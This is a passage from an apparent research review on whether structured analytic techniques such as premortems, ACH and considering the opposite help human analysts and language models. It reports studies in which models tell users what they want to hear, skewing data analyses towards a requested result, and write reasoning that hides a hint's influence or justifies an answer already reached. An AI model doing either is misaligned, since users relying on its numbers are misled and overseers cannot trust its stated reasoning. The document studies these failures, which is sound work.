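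Some evidence comes from other tasks. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a realistic setting were less influenced by an anchor after listing arguments against it. Hirt and Markman cite studies in which considering the opposite reduced overconfidence. Those studies come closest to measuring accuracy, since overconfidence is a gap between how sure people are and how often they are right.

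### Premortems and prospective hindsight

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method for project teams. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a version in which the leader announces that the project has failed, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons. They take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein intended the method partly to let people voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

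Klein supported the method with a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already occurred. He wrote that doing this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and many later writers have repeated the figure. The claim overstates what the experiments could show. Mitchell and her colleagues looked at how many reasons people gave for an event and what kind they were, but the events were hypothetical, so nobody could check whether the reasons were correct.

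Their experiments suggest why the method might work. The researchers varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the event as certain, but placing it in the past made little difference by itself. If the same holds for premortems, the useful part is the leader's statement that the plan has failed, because asking what might go wrong lets people answer that probably nothing will.

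Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in a 2010 experiment, which Collins summarises in *The premortem*. The 178 university students, split across five conditions, evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

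As with ACH, lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Because of the explanation bias, people who explain a failure should come to think it more likely, so a premortem would probably have lowered confidence in an excellent plan too. The experiment shows that a premortem lowers confidence more than an ordinary list of drawbacks does. To find out whether it also makes confidence more accurate, researchers would need to test it on plans whose results they could later observe.

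Reports from working teams suggest that premortems help teams find risks, but are less encouraging about whether teams act on them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It concluded that the method had made teams much better at identifying risks, though the reviewers were experienced with the method rather than outside evaluators.

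*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams early in a year-long project. The teams identified an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was one of the main worries, but few teams scaled back their designs. As with the UK analysts who used ACH, better thinking about the problem did not reliably lead to a different decision.

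### When more counterarguments backfire

Asking people to think of too many alternatives can increase bias. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult, and their hindsight bias increased.

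The researchers attribute this to people drawing conclusions from how hard the task feels as well as from what they have written. Someone who struggles to find a seventh alternative may decide that there can't be many good ones and that the actual outcome was almost inevitable, so a longer list can leave them less convinced that things could have turned out differently.

Later research broadly supports this, but most of it tested the general idea rather than closely repeating the 2002 experiment. Journals have retracted several of Sanna's later papers, so results from other researchers carry more weight here. Two experiments on belief perseverance, in which people keep a belief after learning that its basis was false, produced a similar pattern. People who listed many reasons for an alternative outcome held on to the original belief more firmly than people who listed only a few, and more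 firmly than people who received the standard procedure with no remedy.

In 2018 Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson published a meta-analysis of 263 studies in which people listed either a few or many examples before making a judgement. They found a medium-sized effect on average, but correcting for publication bias reduced it by up to a third. The danger is therefore probably real, but smaller than the early experiments suggested. The feeling of ease or difficulty explained only about a third to a half of the effect.

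An analyst working alone should probably develop two or three good alternatives rather than fill a quota. A group can produce a long list even if each member contributes only a few items. Roose's teams had about seven members each, so their 17.8 reasons came to fewer than three per person.

### From listing assumptions to explaining alternatives

In the experiments, people who had explained one outcome judged more evenly after they explained another plausible one. Nobody has shown that listing assumptions makes judgements more accurate. A list may still help readers see what a conclusion depends on, and it may sometimes lead an analyst to think of an alternative. But an analyst can list "Iraq's denials are part of a deception" as an assumption without coming to doubt it.

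Explaining an alternative outcome can make it seem more likely. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Tetlock found that people who had imagined many detailed futures gave too much probability to too many of them, so their probabilities added up to more than 1. The UK analysts made the same mistake with the four tribes. Heuer and Pherson objected that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline possible futures rather than to predict. This is a fair defence of scenario papers, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to give a probability.

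A small change to the key assumptions check would bring it closer to the experiments. For each important assumption, the analyst would suppose it is false, explain how that came about and describe what evidence they would then expect. For the tubes, the analyst would write a paragraph supposing Iraq is buying them for rockets, then compare it with the reports on file. A trial could give one group the ordinary list, another this version and a third the same amount of time to use as they like, then compare the groups' Brier scores on questions with known answers.

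## What the techniques assume about the reasoner, and whether it holds for language models

Each structured technique is meant to correct a particular weakness in human analysts. A language model may not have that weakness, or it may make mistakes at a step the technique doesn't address. Researchers have measured most of these weaknesses in language models, but the results vary so much between models that they are of little use unless the model is named.

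Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models questions that psychologists had written to document human biases. Of ten questions about beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the later but small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On six questions about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble or a sure sum, more advanced models tended to answer more like humans. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of them and Claude 3 Opus to four. These are old models, and well-known questions may have appeared in their training text along with the answers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that models simply copy human biases, or that newer models lose them all.

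### Favouring the first hypothesis

ACH and considering the opposite both assume that people who have settled on an answer keep it too long. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether nine models do the same, using conversations in which the right answer can change. For example, a model might be told that Atools normally have some property and that Kitylu is an Atool, asked whether Kitylu has the property, and later told that Kitylu is an exception. The names are invented, so a model cannot answer from memory. After each new fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown.

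The researchers measured bias on turns where a model had just answered yes. They took its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer and subtracted its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. A gap of 0 means the model was equally accurate in both cases. The table gives the gap for general rules with exceptions, as in the Kitylu example, and for properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories.

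| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | .94 | .25 |
| GPT-5-mini | .67 | .00 |
| Qwen3-32B | .67 | .30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | .01 | .07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .55 | .36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .22 | .48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .09 | .25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | .08 | .18 |

On the rules with exceptions, when a fact invalidated GPT-5.1's previous answer, the model gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B's bias almost disappeared when it wrote a long reasoning trace first, which would leave ACH very little to correct. But reasoning first does not reliably remove the bias, because GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still had a gap of .67.

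"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name for this. A model that repeated its last answer every time would score close to 1 without weighing any evidence at all. The researchers also did not give the task to people, so it cannot show whether these models are more stubborn than analysts. What it does show is that several of them often fail to withdraw a conclusion when they should. (Models also tend to test a guessed rule with examples that fit it, which the next section covers.)

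On the rules with exceptions, the models also had to label each new fact as strengthening the case, weakening it or having no effect. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the right conclusion on only 20% of the same turns. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85% and 15%. These models rated the evidence well but then did not use the ratings. An ACH matrix improves the rating of evidence, which these models already do well. The UK analysts had a similar problem, since ACH helped them judge evidence but not reach better conclusions.

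Most of the models tested did worse at both the conclusion and the label when they were asked for the label first, as in ACH, instead of in the usual order, with the conclusion first. For Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, the share of defeating facts labelled correctly fell from 80% to 41%, and the bias gap rose from .67 to .82. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the yes-or-no question prompts reasoning that helps with both answers. If so, filling in ratings before reaching a conclusion could harm the answers of a model that does not otherwise reason first, though this is an inference from single labels rather than a test of a full matrix.

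### Relieving memory by writing things down

Heuer designed the matrix partly to relieve the analyst's memory, but a language model needs this help less. Everything in its context window (the text it can take in at once) remains available word for word while it writes, so copying the evidence into a table stores nothing new.

But not all the text available to a model influences it equally. In *ATLAS* (2026), a test of long inputs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score for finding information fell from 85 to 50 when the range of input lengths covered was extended from 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a million. Overall scores generally fell less for models that reason before answering. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), four leading models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their context windows were full.

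Competition from similar-looking text may reduce accuracy more than length does. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared inputs of equal length, some padded with neutral text and others with statements in the same format as the evidence. The share of the model's internal attention that stayed on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in lost accuracy, while length explained 2 to 8%. The five models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. If larger models behave the same way, a big ACH matrix could itself reduce accuracy, because it surrounds each important rating with dozens of others in the same format.

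The order of information also affects language models, but the direction of the effect varies. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models relied more on whichever claim came immediately before the question. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that the same piece of evidence influenced four models more when it came first. Two of the four were Qwen3 with and without a reasoning trace, so reasoning did not remove the effect in that study.

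The strongest recent models show much smaller order effects. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and changed the order of the text without changing when the events happened. Choices shifted by 44 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B and 14 in GPT-5.4, but by only 2 in Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.2 in GPT-6 Sol. A technique that protects analysts from order effects would have almost no order effect to correct in GPT-6 Sol on this task.

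The same researchers came close to testing the matrix itself. In their scenarios, two sources disagree and one has a better record of being right. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better record. Qwen3.5-27B identified the more reliable source 99% of the time, but swapping the records hardly changed its choices. The researchers then added text containing no new evidence to the prompt and repeated the test.

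| Addition to the prompt | Shift in Qwen3.5-27B (points) | Shift in Qwen3.6-27B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts in a structured ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a rule for weighing evidence | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped, arranging them in a ledger added little or nothing, and the rule made by far the largest difference. The ledger did make both models more responsive to whether reports came from independent evidence. The choices of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not reflect the sources' records under any condition, and GPT-6 Sol's choices followed them completely without help.

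These scenarios have no correct answer, so a larger shift means more reliance on a source's record, not necessarily better judgement. Still, the results suggest that a matrix helps a model more by repeating the evidence close to the point of decision than by organising it. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) fits this explanation. Accuracy could drop sharply when a task sat in the middle of a long input, but adding a second copy of the task at the end of an 8,000-token input brought all nine models back to within 4 points of normal. The results also make the choice of rule important, and ACH's rule of counting only the minuses is a poor one.

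### Missing the contrary evidence

Much of ACH and the instruction to look for disproof assume that people go wrong because they never confront the evidence against their view. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could check exactly what an AI agent had seen. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running experiments, over many steps. Each agent investigated simulated organisms with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. It could raise, lower or block genes and watch the effects before naming the fault. Because the researchers knew the whole system, they could work out which experiments would distinguish the true fault from other candidates.

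The seven models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6. In 43 of the 60 organisms, some rival explanation fitted the initial symptoms but an available experiment could rule it out. Agents did not look very hard for such experiments, since 24% of those they ran could separate the rivals, compared with 19% for random choices. They still ran at least one in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, typically with 16 more experiments to come, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

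To find the weak step, the researchers gave all seven models records of real investigations and gradually removed the help that came with them.

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible causes and what each predicts | .97 to 1.00 |
| The full record, two causes and what each predicts for every experiment | .88 to 1.00 |
| The full record and two causes, without predictions | .51 to .74 |
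| The full record only | .37 to .77 |
| Nothing (the model ran its own investigation) | .09 to .58 |

Accuracy fell when the models had to work out for themselves what to expect from each cause. With two causes to choose from, an accuracy of .51 is no better than chance. In Bayesian terms, the models struggled to judge the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, which is the judgment every cell of an ACH matrix requires. Karvetski's experiment with a Bayesian method suggested a similar weakness in people.

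The drop in accuracy may overstate the models' weakness. A typical record held 22 experiments, so comparing two causes meant working out 44 sets of predictions, and the models had only 1,024 tokens for their whole response. A procedure that made a model write out each prediction, with enough tokens to do so, might recover some of the lost accuracy. That would be a good reason to use a matrix, although Heuer recommended it for a different reason.

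Newer models also leave evidence unused, partly because they learned so much in training. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked agents 18 questions about datasets of gene activity in individual cells, then secretly removed or reversed the evidence in the files. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 were 95% accurate with the original data and 83% accurate with no data at all. Only 41% of their runs gave the right answer, responded when the evidence was removed and followed it when it was reversed. In one run, the agent chose a gene as "the only option left" after writing that it was missing from the dataset.

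Some of this behaviour is defensible, since a biologist might also suspect a single dataset that contradicts established knowledge, and ruling out the other options is a legitimate way to answer a multiple-choice question. But most agents that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. When the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes had apparently interfered.

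This resembles the Iraq estimate, whose writers knew of the rocket explanation and rejected it. In an ordinary experiment, though, the UK analysts who used ACH tended to forget the base rates, whereas these agents seem to have given too much weight to something like a base rate. A technique that pushed a model further towards its background knowledge would make this fault worse.

An older group of models often neglected evidence across several sciences. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed agents running GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In 68% of the written records, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. An agent changed a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that the researchers'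 statistical model explained, while the surrounding program that prompts the model and runs its tools accounted for 1.5%. This suggests that a procedure may do little to improve reasoning, but the study compared only two general-purpose programs, and neither imposed anything like ACH.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) imposed a protocol that required agents to record their beliefs. The resulting record tied each change in belief to a particular piece of evidence, whereas agents that only planned their work moved between hypotheses and tests without ever stating an updated belief. Such a record is useful only if it reflects what changed the model's beliefs.

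### Whether the written steps produce the conclusion

An analyst's matrix is supposed to let colleagues see how the analyst reached a conclusion. A model's written reasoning can do this only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers have found several ways it may be unfaithful.

The simplest experiment puts a suggested answer in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work in which models usually adopted the suggestion and justified it, almost never mentioning its influence, though they would often have answered differently without it. In one case, the prompt for a trigonometry problem hinted that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internals showed that it reasoned backwards, writing down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4, much as an analyst might fill in a matrix to match a conclusion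 already reached. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

A model may also have settled on its answer before most of the reasoning appears. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their internal activity partway through a trace, and compared it with another model that could read only the text. On general-knowledge questions, the program could predict the answer long before the text-only model could. On graduate-level science questions the gap was much smaller, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer. Stopping the reasoning once the answer had settled cut up to 80% of the text on the easier questions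 and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that several families of reasoning models often settled on an answer well before they stopped writing.

Jia and Mu tested more directly whether the written steps determine the answer. They inserted an error into one step of correct solutions and had the model continue from there to see whether the error carried through. In Gemma-2-9B it did so in 4% of continuations on grade-school mathematics, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on harder reasoning problems. This is a small, old model, but written reasoning also mattered more on hard problems in the much larger DeepSeek-R1. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that reached a similar view, that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

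Training can almost completely separate correct answers from valid written reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. The models still answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds correctly, but never produced a valid line of reasoning. As the paper notes, useful reasoning may still have happened inside the model even when the written reasoning was invalid.

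A complete and sensible-looking ACH matrix may therefore be a justification written after the model has reached its answer. This risk is probably greatest for well-known historical cases. A model asked to analyse Iraq's aluminium tubes has almost certainly read how the case turned out, so it can easily recall the answer, and the matrix is likely to have little effect on its conclusion. The written steps are most likely to affect the conclusion on new and difficult questions, where analysts would most want help. But Jia and Mu's results show that a mistake in one step is also more likely to spread to the conclusion on those questions.

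The UK analysts whose conclusions did not match their own working show that people do not always follow their stated reasoning either. With a model, however, a researcher can change a single rating and rerun the later steps as often as necessary. If reversing the most important ratings does not change the conclusion, the matrix did not produce it.

It also matters when the model fills in the matrix. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimated the likelihood of the evidence before or after stating their conclusions. Earlier text therefore influences later judgements, but this result does not show which order is more accurate.

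### Attachment, careers and the user's wishes

Devil's advocacy and the premortem exist partly because analysts want to protect their reputations and please their managers. A model has no career, and a new instance has no earlier report to defend. In DERELAB, models failed to retract answers, which shows that something resembling attachment can arise within a single conversation, but a user can remove it by starting a new one.

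The pressure on a model comes mainly from the user's request, and it can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, because raters sometimes reward agreement over correctness. A 2026 study described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

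Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, examined what this does to data analysis. They invented price records for 50 hospitals, some of which had merged, and made mergers raise prices by 7 to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, analysed the same file under three instructions. One was to determine the effect of mergers. The other two began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" and "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Most models repeated the analysis 30 times under each instruction.

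The effect was clearest when the user hoped to show no increase. All four of the models just named then reported a much smaller increase than they had under the neutral wording, where they were among the most accurate. Across the fourteen models, the more accurate ones tended to shift their answers more, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more defensible ways to analyse the data and is also better at inferring what the user wants.

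Their request told the model to use the data to show a particular result, which goes further than hinting at a preference. A model could reasonably take that as a request to argue one side. Allen and Peterson reply that helpfulness might affect the presentation but should not change the estimates, which is right for a user who will rely on the numbers. The link between capability and compliance is less certain. The fourteen models compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that capability itself makes a model more compliant.

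Human analysts also disagree when nobody is pressing them for a particular result. Allen and Peterson cite a project in which 29 research teams analysed the same dataset and reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, which range from a slight negative effect to almost triple the odds. Neither the teams' prior beliefs nor their expertise explained the differences. These differences had no consistent direction, whereas the models' estimates moved towards what the user wanted, so the models' error is easier to predict and probably easier to prevent.

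The obvious remedy is to keep the desired answer out of the request. An agency can withhold the minister's preferred answer from a model, though not from its analysts. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was considerably lower when users asked questions than when they made statements, and higher when they wrote in the first person. "Did the mergers raise prices?" is therefore a safer prompt than "I think the mergers raised prices."

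Techniques that tell a model which side to argue work against this remedy, since assigning a model the role of devil's advocate effectively tells it which conclusion to reach. A neutral request to think again is less of a problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pressure from the user produced a clearly different pattern of answers from neutral reconsideration. It also found that models were more sycophantic when they worked as agents, significantly so in five of six models, so a long multi-step procedure does not automatically protect against sycophancy. Using a second model is not automatically a protection either, because it may share the first model's errors even though it has no tendency to defend the first model's answer.

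### When counterarguments are hard to find

People asked for ten alternatives seem to take the difficulty of finding them as a sign that few good ones exist. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens in language models, so what follows is inference. A model can write a tenth counterargument about as readily as a second, and no experiment has shown that it has anything like a feeling of effort. Asking a model for many alternatives therefore probably does not backfire in this direct way. The closest measurable equivalent to ease is the probability that a model assigns to its own words as it writes them. Ríos-García and colleagues found that this probability was somewhat lower for GPT-OSS-120B in the scientific fields where agents did worse. But although researchers can measure this probability, it does not necessarily affect the model's conclusion.

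An indirect route is more plausible. Models learn from human writing, in which "it is hard to see how else this could have happened" usually leads to a confident conclusion. If a model writes such a sentence in its reasoning trace, the text that follows may well be more confident too. Several far-fetched alternatives at the end of a list could have a similar effect by making the original answer look better by comparison. To separate these causes, a researcher could have one model write lists of two and ten alternatives and give them to another model that did not have to produce them.

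Fluency also removes a source of evidence. When a person can't think of a good objection to a view, that is weak but real evidence that the view is sound. A model that can produce ten plausible objections to any view doesn't get this evidence. The greater danger for a model may then be abandoning a correct answer because it has generated so many reasons to doubt it, whereas for people it is holding on to a wrong one.

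Some models change their answers for no good reason. Gogleva and colleagues included 43 results that could not distinguish between the two possible causes, because the causes' predictions differed by less than the measurement noise. When asked whether to keep or revise a working hypothesis, the seven models revised it in 5 to 13 of these cases. In DERELAB, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant facts on the branching family trees, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. Asking for ten counterarguments would be much riskier with Llama-3.1-8B than with the other two. GPT-5.1 might need such a prompt, because it rarely withdrew an answer even when it should have.

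## Prompting a single model to follow structured techniques

The easiest way to get a language model to use a structured technique is to describe the steps in its prompt. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested such prompts on a rule-finding game, open-ended investigations, forecasts and standard tests of bias. Two instructions taken from psychology helped reasoning models find hidden rules. Most of the other instructions made little difference, and a few made answers worse.

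### What a fair test needs

Structured techniques tend to make answers longer and more orderly, and readers may prefer such answers even when they are wrong. Evaluations should therefore score answers for accuracy, which is possible when a problem has a known solution or the outcome of a forecast event is known.

The control prompt should differ from the tested prompt only in the technique. If the control asks only for a percentage, while a premortem prompt has the model write three paragraphs first, any improvement might come from the writing rather than from imagining failure. A stricter control would ask the model to reason step by step without prescribing a method. The UK trial of ACH was strict in this sense, because the control analysts also had to explain their reasoning.

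Comparisons also need to account for computation, because a ten-step procedure can use many times as much text as a direct answer, and a model might improve just as much by writing that much text without the procedure. Researchers can limit the responses to both prompts to the same length, or average several answers from the control prompt.

A test also needs several models, because an instruction to doubt the current answer could help a model that changes its answers too rarely, such as GPT-5.1, and harm one that changes them too readily, such as Llama-3.1-8B. It needs many different problems and, if it tries many prompts, a correction for chance results. Out of 37 prompts with no effect, about two would appear statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

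### Finding a hidden rule

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12, hear that it fits, and become surer of the wrong rule. Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced one, though 21 eventually did. Those six had tried an average of 1.79 triples that broke their current idea for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

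*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a game for language models. Each game starts with a triple that fits four plausible rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". On each of 45 turns, the model states its current guess, proposes a new triple and learns whether that triple fits the hidden rule. The researchers ran 80 games per model and prompt, using four sets of four rules.

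They compared an ordinary prompt with two instructions from experiments on people. Under "Think-in-Opposites", the model picks a property of its last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property, such as a decreasing triple after an increasing one. Under "Dual-Goal", it looks for two rules at once, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which break it. A triple that breaks the hidden rule then counts as an example of MED instead of a failure.

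The table gives the percentage of games in which the model guessed the rule.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With a reasoning trace* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 48 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35 | 46 | 50 |
| QwQ-32B | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 78 | 78 |
| Average | 42 | 55 | 57 |
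| *Without a reasoning trace* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| Average | 19 | 25 | 13 |

The paper reports that the instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six runs with a reasoning trace, averaged over the two instructions. Across all eleven runs, success averaged 32% with the ordinary prompt, 41% with Think-in-Opposites and 37% with Dual-Goal. The paper refers to eleven models, but it counts the three Qwen3 models twice, so there are eight.

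Dual-Goal lowered the average success rate of models run without a reasoning trace, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 33% to 10%. These models wrote only about 6 to 24 tokens per turn, which left them little room to work out two rules and choose a useful test.

The researchers did not equalise computation. With a reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B generated 58% more text per turn under Think-in-Opposites and almost twice as much under Dual-Goal. But extra text cannot explain all of the gains. Qwen3-14B generated only 1% more under Dual-Goal, yet its success rate rose from 34% to 58%. QwQ-32B generated 17% less under Think-in-Opposites and still improved.

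Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced confirmation bias. Models that more often tested triples that didn't fit their own guess tended to find more rules, and the instructions increased such tests in 18 of 22 comparisons. But reduced confirmation bias can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B found more rules when it wrote a reasoning trace, even though its ratio of guess-breaking to guess-fitting triples fell from 0.50 to 0.14. QwQ-32B's ratio hardly changed under Think-in-Opposites. Its triples may have become more varied, and varied tests can be informative even when each one fits the current guess.

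The scoring may also overstate how much the instructions help. A game counts as solved if any guess in the 45 turns is right, even if the model later abandons it. An instruction that produces more varied guesses would therefore raise the score without helping the model recognise the right one. Analysts have to hand in a single conclusion, so scoring only the final guess would be closer to their task.

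Looking for counterexamples also suits this game particularly well. The game's rules were generally broad, so models had to try sequences that didn't fit their guesses to find the rules. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a test that fits the guess can still refute it, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. For example, someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers" will learn of the mistake by trying 1-2-3.

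Think-in-Opposites also helped in a second game, the Blicket test, where a machine turns on when certain objects are on it. The player has to find out which objects matter and whether one is enough or all are necessary. The instruction raised average success from 52% to 62% in five models with a reasoning trace, but the average stayed at about 44% in four runs without a trace. Seeing the same pattern in both games makes the result for reasoning models more convincing. It is less clear how much the instruction helps the strongest models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about four games out of 80 in the number game, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

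### Choosing from twelve techniques

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, gave models something much closer to an analyst's full set of tools. They built 988 cases from finished documents, including research papers, company filings, reports on computer outages and official accident investigations. An AI pipeline removed the conclusions and kept the facts. In an accident case, for example, a model saw the timeline, equipment and alarms but not the official cause. In each case, the model then had to propose hypotheses and give evidence for each one.

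Fifteen models worked on the cases under two conditions. In the baseline, they answered in a single pass. In the other, they could choose from a library of 12 skills adapted from a handbook by Pherson and Heuer, and pass the notes from each skill on to the next. The library included ACH, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy, a premortem and structured brainstorming.

A separate model, Seed-2.0-Pro, compared anonymous answers in pairs, judging each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers then converted the results into chess-style ratings. Without the techniques, about 340 points separated the best model from the worst. With them, Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, and its share of wins rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 points, and its share of wins fell from 72% to 57%. Nine models gained and six lost, and the average change was almost exactly zero. A model's baseline strength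 did not predict whether it would benefit.

The techniques had opposite effects in different fields, which the overall average obscures. In finance, computer outages and accident investigation, they raised ratings by an average of 25 points and helped 11 of the 15 models. In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, they lowered ratings by 25 points and hurt 12 of the 15. One likely reason is that the cases from finance, outages and accidents allowed any number of hypotheses, while the scientific cases allowed only one. Techniques such as brainstorming produce more possibilities, which helps a model list hypotheses but not choose among them. The fields differ in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

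Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' working notes and found a problem they call candidate compression, in which a model develops several plausible explanations in its notes but leaves most of them out of its answer. They did not count how often this happened. It probably explains little of the loss in the scientific fields, since every model had to drop all but one hypothesis there. That loss more likely comes from choosing badly or from blending several ideas into one vague claim. Good intermediate work did not reliably improve the answer.

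All these ratings measure a judge's preference, not accuracy. The judge is given the same incomplete facts as the models, so it can assess how well those facts support a hypothesis but not whether the hypothesis is true. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge did overall, though agreement was weaker in biomedicine. On individual comparisons, Seed-2.0-Pro and a second judge model agreed only 66% of the time. The researchers also derived hypotheses from the finished documents and entered them as an anonymous competitor. These came fourth, behind three of the models answering without the techniques.

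The study also gave models more computation when they used the techniques, and it doesn't report a separate effect for each technique. ACH might have helped while another technique did harm, or the reverse. A better test could use the accident cases, where official investigators had named a probable cause, and check whether a model's hypotheses included that cause with and without ACH.

### Forecasting with 38 prompts

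Forecasts are easier to score because events show which were right. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The team included Tetlock and Mellers, who have long studied human forecasting. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

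The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 prompts each added or changed an instruction. The table shows how some of those instructions affected the Brier score. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −.011 |
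| Reason step by step | −.011 |
| List pros and cons | −.009 |
| Premortem | −.008 |
| Review the answer for errors | −.004 |
| Simulate a debate | −.003 |
| Beware of overconfidence | .000 |
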